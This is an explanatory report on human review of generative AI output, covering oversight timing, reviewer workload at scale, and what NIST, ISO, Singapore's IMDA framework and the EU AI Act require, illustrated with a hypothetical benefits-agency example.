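# Human Review of Generative AI: Emerging Oversight Standards and the Problem of Scale

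## What human review of generative AI is for

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to an instruction. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as the class of models that imitate the structure and characteristics of their input data to produce synthetic content. Most systems in use today are built on foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. NIST's 2024 risk profile for generative AI uses the term mainly to refer to these models. Organisations use generative AI to draft letters, summarise files, answer customers and write code. Some of the output is wrong, and the usual precaution is to have a person review it.

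In human review, a person examines a particular AI output before or after it takes effect. Review is one form of human oversight, the wider set of arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct and stop an AI system. Some forms of oversight, such as a stop button or a decision not to use a system in certain cases, do not require anyone to examine an output.

Official definitions of oversight differ in breadth. ISO's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, an international standard that had reached its final draft by June 2026, covers human control and monitoring of AI systems throughout their life cycle. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses a narrower definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It counts as oversight only the active involvement of at least one person who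 monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The paper covers automated decisions of every kind, including those that follow fixed rules, and few of its examples involve generated text, but its observations about the people who monitor such systems also apply to generative AI.

Two organisations usually share the work of human review. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it, while the deployer uses it. For example, a company that sells a letter-drafting tool is a provider, and a benefits agency whose caseworkers use the tool is a deployer. Under a non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, the deployer decides how much autonomy to give the system in its own process, and the provider has to build the technical means for that level. An agency that wants caseworkers to approve every letter therefore depends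 on its provider for a screen that lets them do this properly.

### Before, during or after

The moment at which a person looks at an output determines what that person can still do about an error.

Under approval, nothing takes effect until a person accepts it, so a drafted letter waits in a queue. Under supervision, outputs take effect immediately, while a person watches and can intervene. A team leader might follow a chatbot's live conversations with customers, take over one that is going wrong, or switch the chatbot off. In review afterwards, someone examines outputs that have already taken effect and can at best reverse them or repair the damage. The EDPS regards real-time oversight as the most consequential because the operator can still act before the output does harm.

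The phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" fit these arrangements only loosely. "In the loop" usually means approval, and AESIA uses it for partly automated actions in which a person intervenes beforehand every time. "On the loop" has a less settled meaning. AESIA uses it for fully automated actions that a person reviews afterwards and can reverse. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), from a European Commission expert group, used the same phrase for a person who can intervene while the system is being designed and who monitors it in operation, which is closer to supervision. Two parties could sign a contract promising a human on the loop, with one expecting somebody who can stop a message and the other an auditor who reads it a week later. It is safer to specify when the person reviews the system's actions and what they can then do. AESIA also uses "human in command"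 for the person who is ultimately responsible for the system and makes the critical decisions about it, and it wants such a person in every case.

For uses that EU law classes as high-risk, AESIA generally recommends that a person validate each action, even when the volume is high. It is wary of on-the-loop oversight for these uses because the harm may be hard to undo. Yet it concedes in the same passage that a person often cannot intervene in every action because the system handles too many. Both points are reasonable, but a deployer with a large volume of high-risk output cannot easily act on both.

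### Three purposes of review

Organisations introduce human review for different reasons and do not always say which. They may want to correct individual outputs, learn how often the system fails, or make a person answerable for what the system produces.

Review for correction deals with errors in individual outputs, such as a letter to a particular claimant. It works if the reviewer reads the output, recognises the error and can change it in time. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) calls oversight effective when a person's involvement tangibly improves outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm. It mainly has this kind of correction in mind.

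One purpose of human review is to learn how the system performs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, explains why testing before release cannot fully show this. Controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and a model can give different outputs for the same input. To find out how often its system fails, an organisation has to examine outputs from actual use. It can review a sample, even after the outputs have taken effect, but the sample must be representative and reviewers must record what they find. AESIA asks that the system log both the action it proposed and the action the responsible person finally took, and comparing the two is a natural starting point.

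Answerability means that somebody should be able to explain the decision, and the claimant should know that a human being is responsible for it. AESIA places final responsibility for a system's actions on people in the organisations that provide and use it. A person's signature is not enough to make this fair. Drawing on the legal and technical literature, EDPS lists conditions for effective oversight: the operator needs a means of intervening, the information to judge the output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that suit the role. When these are missing, the person in charge may become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a collision, but a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technological system by putting the blame on the nearest human operator.

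From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Advisers in such offices could be responsible for classifications they had little chance to change.

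### Example: a reply to a benefits claimant

A hypothetical case shows how the purposes differ. A claimant writes to a benefits agency to ask why her housing payment has fallen and how she can contest the decision. A language model drafts the reply. The reply explains the reduction correctly but gives the appeal deadline as three months, when the rules allow one month.

A caseworker has 200 draft letters to approve in a seven-hour day, or about two minutes each. He reads one, finds it clear and polite, and approves it under his name without opening the rules.

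The agency now has someone answerable for the draft, at least formally. But it has not corrected the error, which may cause the claimant to miss her deadline. It has also learned nothing, because its records show an approved draft, just as they would if the draft had been correct.

Suppose the agency sends 4,000 of these replies a month, and at the end of the month an experienced colleague checks a random sample of 100 against the file and the rules. She finds four with the wrong deadline. The agency can now estimate that roughly 4 per cent of its replies, or about 160 a month, contain the fault, and it can look for the cause. Sampling works well as a way of learning about the fault, but it does very little to correct the letters. It has reached four claimants, some of them perhaps too late, while about 156 others hold a faulty letter that nobody has identified. EDPS raises the same objection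 to sampling in general, that harm may already have happened and that people whose cases fall outside the sample have no immediate way to put it right.

In a similar running example from AESIA's guide, a system proposes an amount of aid for a family, and a public official validates each proposal against the family's economic and social information. AESIA chooses to require approval before the decision takes effect because the decision is not urgent and matters a great deal to the family. This choice seems right, but the time the official has to review that information limits how good the validation can be.

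### Why generated output is slow to check

Checking a machine's work can be easy when the system sorts items into a few classes, because the reviewer only has to decide whether each label fits. Generated output differs in several ways, each of which makes review slower.

Reviewing generated text is open-ended because the reviewer does not know how many errors there are or what kind to look for. A 300-word letter may contain fifteen statements about dates, amounts and rules, any of which could be wrong, and it may omit the one thing the claimant needed to know. EDPS notes that an operator can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows a driving offence. Reviewing a letter is more like judging the offence. Rao and colleagues note that a model's behaviour given the same input may vary slightly or a great deal, so a caseworker who approved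 yesterday's answer to a common question still has to read today's.

Generated text is also fluent whether or not it is true. When a colleague is unsure, their writing often turns vague or clumsy at that point, and an experienced editor looks there first. A language model's output has few such signs, so the wrong deadline reads as well as the correct payment. Reviewers can ask the system for its reasons, but EDPS warns that explanations that merely seem coherent can lend credibility to a flawed model. Reviewers would also have to check any explanation written by a language model.

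Often there is no single right answer, and two good caseworkers could write the claimant different but acceptable letters. The EDPS advises organisations to give operators criteria for tasks that lack a clear ground truth (an agreed correct answer to compare against). Without criteria, one reviewer will rewrite the tone of every letter while another passes anything free of factual mistakes. This inconsistency weakens correction, and it also weakens learning because the agency cannot tell from the number of changes how often the system fails.

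Finally, checking a draft can take almost as long as writing one. Suppose a caseworker needs ten minutes to read the file and look up the rule, and five minutes to write the letter. If a model writes the letter and she wants to be sure it is right, she still needs those ten minutes, plus perhaps two to read the draft, so she saves three minutes. If she approves the draft after only reading it, she saves thirteen minutes, but she hasn't checked it against the file or the rule.

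The effort needed to check AI output varies with the task. A reviewer can compare a payment with a database entry in seconds, and a programmer can run tests on generated code, though tests only cover what somebody thought to test. Summaries are probably among the hardest outputs to check, because the only sure way to find what one omits is to read the original.

### When output outgrows reviewers' time

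Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny. Nominal review is review that people carry out and record but that catches few errors.

Management, like automation bias, can reduce human review to a formality. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two disagreed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under policies and targets that prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, EDPS advises deployers to presume that the process is automated, even if staff are formally responsible for the decisions, and to arrange oversight accordingly.

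Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in 1983, in *Ironies of Automation*. An organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. She concluded that the human monitor had "an impossible task". Generative AI adds to the difficulty by increasing the volume of work to review. The benefits agency could go from 200 drafts a day to 2,000 by connecting another mailbox to the system. It would then need ten caseworkers instead of one to keep even the two-minute review, and fifty-eight for the twelve-minute review.

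Practitioners have noticed that human-driven monitoring is hard to expand as fast as organisations deploy systems. Rao and colleagues list this among the obstacles to monitoring that they collected from workshops in 2025 and from the research literature. They cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's warning that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring at scale.

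Anyone who sets up or judges human review has to work out how much control it still provides when output grows faster than reviewers' time. The agency could have its caseworkers read fewer drafts or read each one faster, use another model to do part of the checking, or send fewer generated replies.

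## What voluntary frameworks and international standards ask for

An organisation choosing among these options will probably look for a published standard on how much review is enough. Public bodies in the United States and Singapore and the international standards organisations have issued documents on overseeing AI, all of them voluntary. These documents help an organisation decide who reviews, what reviewers record and which actions need approval, but are much less helpful in deciding how many outputs one person can properly examine.

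### Oversight as a process to define and assess

In January 2023, NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary framework for organisations that design, develop, deploy, evaluate or acquire AI systems. *AI RMF Core* (2023), the working part of the framework, divides risk management into four functions. Under "govern", an organisation sets its policies and responsibilities. Under "map", it works out what the system is for and whom it could harm. Under "measure", it tests and monitors the system, and under "manage", it acts on its findings. Each function lists outcomes that a well-run organisation should achieve. NIST notes that the actions are not a checklist and that organisations may select the categories that suit their resources. NIST is revising the framework, so the numbering used here may change.

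Map 3.5 deals with oversight directly: "Processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented", in accordance with the organisation's own policies. The benefits agency in the earlier example could define and document its process in a page of instructions that requires a caseworker to approve each letter and lists what the caseworker must compare with the file. Assessing the process takes more effort, because the agency has to find out whether approval at two minutes a letter does any good. Map 3.5 sets no standard for that assessment. An agency could report that it had assessed the process whether it tested caseworkers with letters containing known errors or only confirmed that every letter was signed.

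Map 2.2 calls for the organisation to document the limits of the system's knowledge and how people may use and oversee its output, in enough detail to help those who act on it. For example, the agency could note that the drafting tool often confuses appeal deadlines, so that caseworkers know to check them. Map 3.4 covers operator proficiency, and Govern 2.2 covers training. Measure 1.2 calls for regular assessment of whether existing controls are effective. Human review is one of those controls, so an agency that follows this outcome has to estimate periodically what share of errors its caseworkers catch. If it cannot, Measure 1.1 still calls for it to document the risks that it will not or cannot measure. A record that the number of missed deadline errors is unknown would be more useful to managers than a list of approvals.

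NIST bases the amount of oversight on risk. Under Govern 1.3, an organisation determines how much risk management it needs from its risk tolerance, the risk it is prepared to accept. Under Map 5.1, it estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. NIST also publishes a voluntary Playbook of suggested actions for achieving the framework's outcomes. According to *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a summary by the US privacy organisation EPIC, these actions include setting risk criteria "to guide oversight resource allocation". The agency could therefore give its most experienced caseworkers the letters that reduce or refuse a benefit, and spend little time on acknowledgements. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle how long a caseworker needs for a refusal. Two agencies with identical letters but different risk tolerances could allow two minutes and twelve minutes, and both would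 be consistent with the framework.

In July 2024, NIST adapted the framework to generative AI in a profile published as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024), which is also voluntary and covers all sectors. The profile describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One of them, "Human-AI Configuration", includes automation bias. NIST expects this bias to grow as the technology becomes more reliable, because people may rely on it too much or rate its content above that from other sources. It also warns that a system may produce made-up reasoning or citations to support a wrong answer. A caseworker who only checks that a letter cites a rule could therefore approve a letter citing a rule that does not exist.

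The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), lists human review among the general themes of the NIST profile. Because generative systems produce many kinds of output for many kinds of user, their use "may warrant additional human review", along with more documentation and management oversight. This cautious wording leaves the organisation to decide whether the extra review is necessary.

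The profile's suggested actions are more specific. Those under "govern" that bear most closely on human review are:

- GV-1.6-003, which suggests that an organisation's inventory of its generative AI systems include "Human oversight roles and responsibilities"
- GV-3.2-001, which calls for independent evaluations whose type and robustness are "proportional to the identified risks"
- GV-3.2-003, which covers acceptable use policies for "human-AI configurations", including criteria for the queries that a system should refuse
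- GV-1.3-002, which begins "Establish minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" and makes those thresholds part of the decision to deploy.

Refusal criteria can reduce reviewers' workload as well as risk. If the agency's tool were set not to draft anything about appeals, caseworkers would write appeal letters themselves and have no generated deadlines to check.

The action on thresholds comes closest to a minimum standard, although NIST leaves the figure to the organisation and applies it to the system rather than its reviewers. The agency could set a threshold for the tool and its caseworkers together. Suppose it allows no more than 20 of its 4,000 monthly letters to go out with a wrong deadline. If the tool makes this mistake in 160 letters, and caseworkers review all of them, they must catch at least 140, a detection rate of 87.5 per cent. The agency can then test whether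 its caseworkers achieve that rate in the time they have. If they don't, it has a reason to delay the deployment or change the process.

The US state of Oregon has turned the framework into a form for its own staff. *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) is part of the state's policy on responsible AI use and maps its contents to NIST's functions. For repetitive batch work, it allows that "sampling may constitute sufficient human review", and it gives the example of AI-assisted optical character recognition, which turns images of text into searchable text. The example matters because a reviewer can compare the result with the original image and most of the errors are misread characters. A batch of letters to claimants is also repetitive, but each letter applies rules to a different person's circumstances. For uses it flags as higher-risk, Oregon requires a more detailed account of the risks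 and of the human review.

According to the form, the reviewer should also be able to say honestly before release, "I am responsible for this", and accept the blame if the output is wrong. This test may discourage careless approval, but it is harder to apply when reviewers check only a sample of a batch, because they accept responsibility for pages they have not seen.

### Volume as an open problem

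NIST returned to the question of scale in March 2026 with AI 800-4, the report by Rao and colleagues on monitoring AI systems after deployment. It addresses the whole field, including developers, deployers and researchers, and sets no requirements. *New Report*, NIST's accompanying announcement, describes the report's main contribution as identifying and documenting challenges and reporting experts' views.

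Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 specialists from US federal agencies, another had 26 invited experts from universities, civil society and industry, and the third had 157 participants. Across the workshops, about 200 participants came from outside government. Two members of the team then sorted the participants' statements by theme. This method works well for identifying the difficulties practitioners recognise, but it cannot measure how common each difficulty is or how many errors result from it.

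The barrier mentioned earlier, "Scaling human-driven monitoring alongside rapid rollouts", arises when an organisation adds users or locations and has to fit human monitoring into the process at the higher volume. One participant asked how human annotation of outputs should interact with an AI checker, a model that assesses another model's output. The report does not answer this. Its open questions include how to balance automated monitoring with human-validated monitoring and how often to monitor.

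Other findings help explain why hiring more reviewers isn't enough. Participants pointed to the cost of keeping a person in the loop and the difficulty of recruiting qualified experts and training existing staff. They also lacked good reference answers to judge outputs against. Research that Rao and colleagues cite describes such answers as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" once a system is in use. The benefits agency can check an appeal deadline against the rules, but it has no reference answer for whether a letter explained a complicated reduction clearly.

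One participant complained of a lack of standards for judging monitoring itself. The AI RMF, which includes outcomes on assessing controls and monitoring systems in production, had by then been available for more than two years, so practitioners evidently wanted something more specific. Participants were also still asking whether monitoring should depend on the level of risk, although NIST's profile had suggested in 2024 that organisations allocate risk management resources by the severity and likelihood of harm. Deployers who accept this principle still have to work out how much monitoring a given risk calls for.

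### What an ISO certificate covers

A supplier asked about human review may produce a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard first published in 2023. The standard contains requirements and guidance for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation directs its work with AI. OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2026), an entry in its catalogue of AI policies, summarises the requirements as establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving such a system. The standard is for organisations that provide or use products or services with AI in them, and iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* confirms that it applies to those of any size or type.

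An organisation can ask an independent body to certify that its management system meets ISO/IEC 42001. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* compares 42001 to ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. An ISO 9001 certificate shows that a manufacturer manages quality in an orderly way, but it does not grade the products. Similarly, a 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI and does not measure how many errors its reviewers catch. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify, which should make certificates more trustworthy, but certification still does not test human review.

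The management system can still influence review. NIST has published a table that matches the AI RMF's outcomes to the final draft of 42001. It pairs the outcome on ongoing monitoring and periodic review with clauses on AI risk assessment, risk treatment and system impact assessment. It pairs the outcome on keeping and resourcing an inventory of AI systems with guidance on resources, including human resources. If the benefits agency adopted 42001 and chose human review to treat the risk of wrong letters, the caseworkers' hours would count among those resources. An internal auditor could then ask why the agency was sending 2,000 letters a day when it had planned for 200.

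A customer who receives a certificate should therefore ask whether it covers the system in question, how much time reviewers have for each output, and when anyone last measured the errors they miss. An organisation with a sound management system ought to have the answers already.

ISO/IEC 42105, the guidance on human oversight mentioned in the previous section, is closer to the subject of review. It is meant for organisations of every type and extends an earlier technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, on the controllability of automated AI systems. The German standards institute's entry for the draft, DIN's *Information technology* (2025), dates the text to November 2025 and the end of the public enquiry to 16 February 2026. On 20 June 2026, ISO listed it as a final draft at stage 50.20, when the text goes to the secretariat as a proof or to the members for an eight-week vote. A vote already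 open on that date would have closed by mid-August, but the standard's last confirmed status is a final draft awaiting approval. An organisation should check ISO's catalogue before citing 42105 in a policy or contract.

The stated scope of 42105 does not mention output volume or reviewer workload. ISO presents the document as guidance, while the draft European standard prEN 18229-3 also contains requirements for human oversight, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

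### Approval at significant checkpoints

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), addresses volume more openly. It offers guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents, whether they build or buy them. An agent is software built on a generative model that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a user's goal, such as searching files, updating a database or making a payment. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, updated it on 5 June, and plans further revisions.

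IMDA's framework starts from the premise that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale", so it describes four levels of human involvement. At the first, the agent proposes actions and a person reviews and approves each one. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, and the person can take over at any time. At the third, it needs approval only after failures or at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, the agent acts without approval while a person observes, and the organisation may audit its actions afterwards.

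To decide where approval is necessary, IMDA advises organisations to define "significant checkpoints or action boundaries". Its examples include:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median distance
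- actions for which a user has asked to give approval, such as purchases above a certain amount.

AESIA, by contrast, generally prefers validation of every high-risk action. IMDA's approach saves the most work when an agent takes many small, harmless steps for each important one. An agent that reads forty documents and then changes one record might need approval once. The benefits agency would save much less. Its tool produces letters, and IMDA counts sending communications as irreversible, so almost every letter would need approval. At 2,000 letters a day, the agency would have the same queue as before unless it exempted some kinds of letter.

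IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and clear, without long logs or raw data, and include useful details such as the action's risk or a confidence score. The reviewer may only need to approve or reject a simple action, but it may be better to let them edit a complicated one, such as an agent's plan, before approving it. For a high-risk action, the organisation can require a written justification. Short requests work when a sentence can convey the action's risk. But a caseworker checking a letter also needs the claimant's file, and a summary from the system that wrote the letter could leave out the fact that shows the letter is wrong.

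Tencent, the Chinese technology company, contributed an account of how its coding agent CodeBuddy applies these ideas. The agent can read files without approval but needs approval to edit a file, which lasts for one session. Approval for a shell command, an instruction to the computer's operating system, can remain valid for a project or for that command. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language, including any side effects. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, the system can require approval again. For example, an engineer who approved a command that fetches documentation might need to approve a similar command that also writes an unexpected file.

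These settings protect engineers from constant interruptions, but they also mean that one approval can cover many later actions that nobody examines. The number of approvals is therefore a poor measure of how many actions people have reviewed. Effective review then depends largely on whether the software detects the commands that a person should check.

The framework's other examples keep people closer to the finished output. PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports in seconds. Its specialists treat the result as a first draft and check that it is accurate and complete before anyone relies on it. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, keeps human approval at stages such as shortlisting and final selection. It trains recruiters to notice where its agents may misjudge people, including candidates with unusual career paths. The companies' accounts show what a reasonable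 design looks like, but they are weak evidence that the designs work because none of the three companies reports how many errors reviewers caught or how long they spent on each output.

IMDA recognises that people may stop paying attention at the checkpoints. It recommends regular audits of human oversight and tracking override rates (the share of reviewed actions that people change or reject) and response times. A low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping, and short response times may indicate automation bias or fatigue. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ markedly from those of their colleagues. Each of these warning signs needs further investigation. For example, reviewers of a very accurate system will also have a low override rate. IMDA does not specify what rate is too low or what time is too short.

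IMDA also recommends that reviewers have enough expertise to judge the action, and notes that people who build software by instructing an agent may be unable to assess the code. It recommends combining human approval with automated monitoring, including agents that monitor other agents, and denying actions by default when approval is unavailable, such as when supervisors can't be reached. The benefits agency could apply the same rule to an overloaded queue, so that letters wait when caseworkers run out of time. Claimants would get slower replies, but managers would notice the shortage of review capacity from the backlog, before complaints came in.

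### How the documents compare

The entries for the two ISO/IEC standards refer to their stated scope and, for 42001, to the clauses in NIST's comparison.

| Document | Does it ask for review of every output? | Does it scale oversight to risk? | Does it set a workload limit or a minimum detection rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | No. Map 3.5 leaves the process to the organisation. | Yes. Govern 1.3 links the level of risk management to risk tolerance. | Its outcomes on oversight set neither. |
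| NIST AI 600-1 | Its general theme is that generative AI may warrant additional review. | Yes. It suggests evaluations in proportion to risk. | Its governance actions suggest thresholds for the system but give no figure for reviewers. |
| AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues | No. It sets no requirements. | It leaves open whether monitoring should depend on risk. | No. It sets no requirements. |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Its scope is the management system, not individual outputs. | It has clauses on risk assessment and treatment. | Its stated scope mentions neither. |
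| ISO/IEC 42105 (final draft) | Its stated scope does not mention this. | Its stated scope does not mention this. | Its stated scope mentions neither. |
| IMDA framework, version 1.5 | No. It recommends approval at significant checkpoints. | Yes. Approval depends on stakes, reversibility and unusual behaviour. | Its guidance on oversight sets neither, but suggests tracking override rates and response times. |

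## What the law and the draft European standard require

The voluntary documents let each organisation decide how many outputs its people examine, but sometimes the law determines this. A lawyer must verify every authority cited in a court filing, while a publisher of AI-generated news can either review an article or label it. Before planning its review, an organisation needs to know which duties apply to its use of AI and whether they cover each output or only the arrangements for oversight.

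### Which uses the AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its main duties on human oversight, in Articles 14 and 26, apply only to high-risk AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and assessing eligibility for public benefits. Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on lifts and medical devices, and AI that forms part of such a product can also be high-risk. Generative AI as such is on neither list. High-risk status covers only a subset of AI uses, according to *The EU AI Act's Transparency Rules*, published by the information site artificialintelligenceact.eu.

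The same language model can therefore be high-risk in one use and not in another. If the benefits agency uses it to explain a payment decision that a caseworker has already made, the tool is probably not high-risk. If the agency uses it to assess whether a claimant qualifies for housing support, Annex III covers the use. The Act exempts some listed uses in which the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people. An agency with a borderline use should take legal advice early, because Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems.

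These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Its preamble cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons. Systems already in use on those dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. An agency that installs an eligibility system in early 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore have until August 2030 to comply.

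The Omnibus also changed a duty that applies to AI systems at every risk level. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that staff who operate and use AI had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support that literacy. The duty also covers caseworkers who only approve drafted letters, but it does not require anyone to train them to find errors.

### What the provider must build

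Article 14 is mainly about design. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
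- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

For an eligibility system, this might mean a screen that shows the proposed decision next to the claimant's file, a way to reject the proposal, and a way to suspend the system when something looks wrong. All five items describe what people must be able to do. The list does not require them to examine every proposal, and Article 14 sets no time for examining one.

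The requirement on automation bias is also modest. The provider has to enable people to remain aware of it, and could perhaps do so with training material and an on-screen reminder. A caseworker who is well aware of automation bias can still miss a wrong date when tired.

Oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Measures assigned to the deployer add to its workload. If a provider specifies that "a trained official must confirm each refusal", for example, the deployer should estimate the cost of that work before buying the system.

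### What the deployer must staff

The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that a deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". In the benefits agency, a competent caseworker knows the eligibility rules, a trained one also knows where the system tends to go wrong, and one with authority can reject a proposal without asking a manager. The Polish employment offices where managers discouraged overrides would have struggled to show that their advisers had this authority.

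Article 26 does not mention time. The word "support" is the most natural basis for arguing that reviewers must have enough of it, since a caseworker given two minutes for a twelve-minute check lacks support she needs. The argument is reasonable, but the Act does not specify an amount of time. The Commission may provide more detail, because the Omnibus added Article 26 to the provisions on which it must issue guidelines.

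Deployers are free to organise their own resources for oversight, but they must follow the provider's instructions for use. If the instructions require a person to confirm each refusal, the agency cannot review a monthly sample instead. If the instructions do not specify how many refusals a person must review, the agency has to choose a level of review that suits the risk and should be ready to defend its choice.

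The deployer must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to consider that using the system according to its instructions may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. A review of sampled decisions could reveal such a risk, for instance by showing that the system often refuses disabled claimants who qualify. An agency whose caseworkers approve all the system's decisions would probably learn of the problem much later, from appeals.

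Deployers must keep the logs that the system generates automatically, where they control them, for at least six months. This allows someone to re-examine old decisions.

### Two people for biometric identification

Only the provision on remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database, sets a number of reviewers. Under Article 14, the deployer may not act or make a decision based on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

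Suppose a stadium may lawfully use such a system to recognise banned supporters, and the system reports 40 matches on the day of a game. If two people must check every match and each check takes three minutes, the checks take four hours of work in total. At 400 matches they would take 40 hours. The stadium could leave some matches unchecked, but then its stewards could not act on them. The rule lets the deployer act only on output that its reviewers can verify, and few other rules on AI link use to verification so closely.

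### The draft European standard on oversight

Articles 14 and 26 use general terms, and European standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. According to the British standards body BSI's entry, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, it contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector. It is mainly for providers, the organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

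The text was still a draft in early October 2026. BSI issued it for comment on 30 July, and DIN published the German edition on 7 August, with a public enquiry until 7 October. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that the European standards organisations have adopted for delayed AI standards. After a positive enquiry, they can skip the formal vote, and comments are held for the next version. If the measure covers this draft, the standard could be published fairly quickly, with any weaknesses that commenters found still in the text.

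Publication alone would have little legal effect. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the Act. Once the Official Journal lists the standard, authorities presume that a provider that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). prEN 18229-3 is still a draft, so a supplier that advertises compliance with it today does not yet benefit from that presumption.

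DIN sells the full draft, but the contents list is free. It names three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Approval of each output before it takes effect is not among them, although the part on biometric identification has a heading on the technical prevention of unreviewed outputs. Another heading is "Overload and conflict", and others cover the time available to react and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

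Those topics are closely related to the problem of scale, and the voluntary frameworks cover some of them only briefly. But the headings don't show what the clauses require. The clause on overload might limit workload, or it might only require the provider to consider overload. The draft also has separate headings for awareness of automation bias and for testing for it, whereas Article 14 mentions only awareness. A provider that has bought the draft could check whether the test would involve real reviewers and known errors.

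### When review replaces a label

Article 50(4) of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not the AI system is high-risk. Deployers must disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A separate exception covers uses that the law authorises for dealing with crime. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

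This duty does not cover the benefits agency's letters to claimants, because private correspondence is not published text. It would probably cover a page on the agency's website about a change to housing support, since public administration and services count as matters of public interest. The agency can either label the page or have someone review it and take responsibility for it.

For human review, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) require one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or similar body can approve, alter or reject the text on grounds of substance, and uses that power in practice. Spell-checking, merely having an editorial policy,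 automated review and cursory approval do not qualify. In the Commission's example, a publisher has to label articles that a second AI system reviews and edits before a human editor makes a superficial grammar check.

The exception no longer applies if an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. For example, if a newsroom uses a model to rewrite an article for a phone app after an editor has checked it, the newsroom must review the new version or label it.

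The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, they come closer to defining adequate review than Articles 14 and 26 do. They rule out the kind of approval the caseworker gave in the earlier example.

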